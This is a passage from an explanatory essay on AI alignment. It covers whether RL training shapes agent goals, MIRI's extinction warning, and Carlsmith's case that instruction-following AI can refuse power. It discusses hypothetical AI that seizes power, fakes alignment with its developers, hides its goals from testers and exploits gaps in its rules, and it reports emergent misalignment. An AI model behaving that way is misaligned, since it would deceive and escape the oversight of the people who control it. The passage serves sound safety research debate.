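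Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning is not an orthogonal method, because some reward functions produce more capable agents than others. Evolution may have worked in a similar way. Humans want food, sex and safety, which are easier to pursue from day to day, rather than wanting above all to spread their genes.

The example is good evidence that the choice of reward affects how capable an agent becomes. It is weaker evidence about the agent's final goal, because an agent may not want the reward it was trained on. An agent rewarded for finding iron might come to value iron for its own sake, or might learn to look for iron only when it is useful. The same intermediate rewards would also help agents with many different final goals. For example, an agent that wanted to build a Minecraft paperclip factory would also need to explore and find iron.

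Taylor accepts that some other design might allow any goal equally well, which is all that a careful defender of orthogonality needs. But she argues that few of the methods people use are like this. If she is right, capable agents will often learn to value exploration or resources during training, and the likelihood claim is false for those goals.

### Current views on what training will produce

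MIRI still expects training to produce the wrong goals. The December 2025 version of its article *The Problem* says that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". This position doesn't require the likelihood claim, because MIRI could accept that training strongly favours certain goals and still believe that developers can't make it favour the ones they want.

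Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, responds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that earn high rewards in training but lead to disaster when the systems become more powerful or meet unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith thinks this worry "has real force" but is less pessimistic than they are.

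His main reason is that developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. They don't need to build one whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue without limit. The workshop AI might have a very odd reason for refusing to melt down the clinic's equipment, but the patients only need it to refuse whenever it has the chance. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition systems, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

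Emergent misalignment offers some support to both sides. Training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers didn't intend, which is what MIRI fears. But the OpenAI team reversed the misalignment with a few hundred harmless examples, so good behaviour can spread beyond the training data as well. Neither result shows what would happen in a system capable enough to hide its goals from its testers.

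Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. An AI might pretend to share its developers' aims, or find a harmful plan that its rules did not forbid. Strange motives would also make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later systems safe. He still thinks it is "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power.
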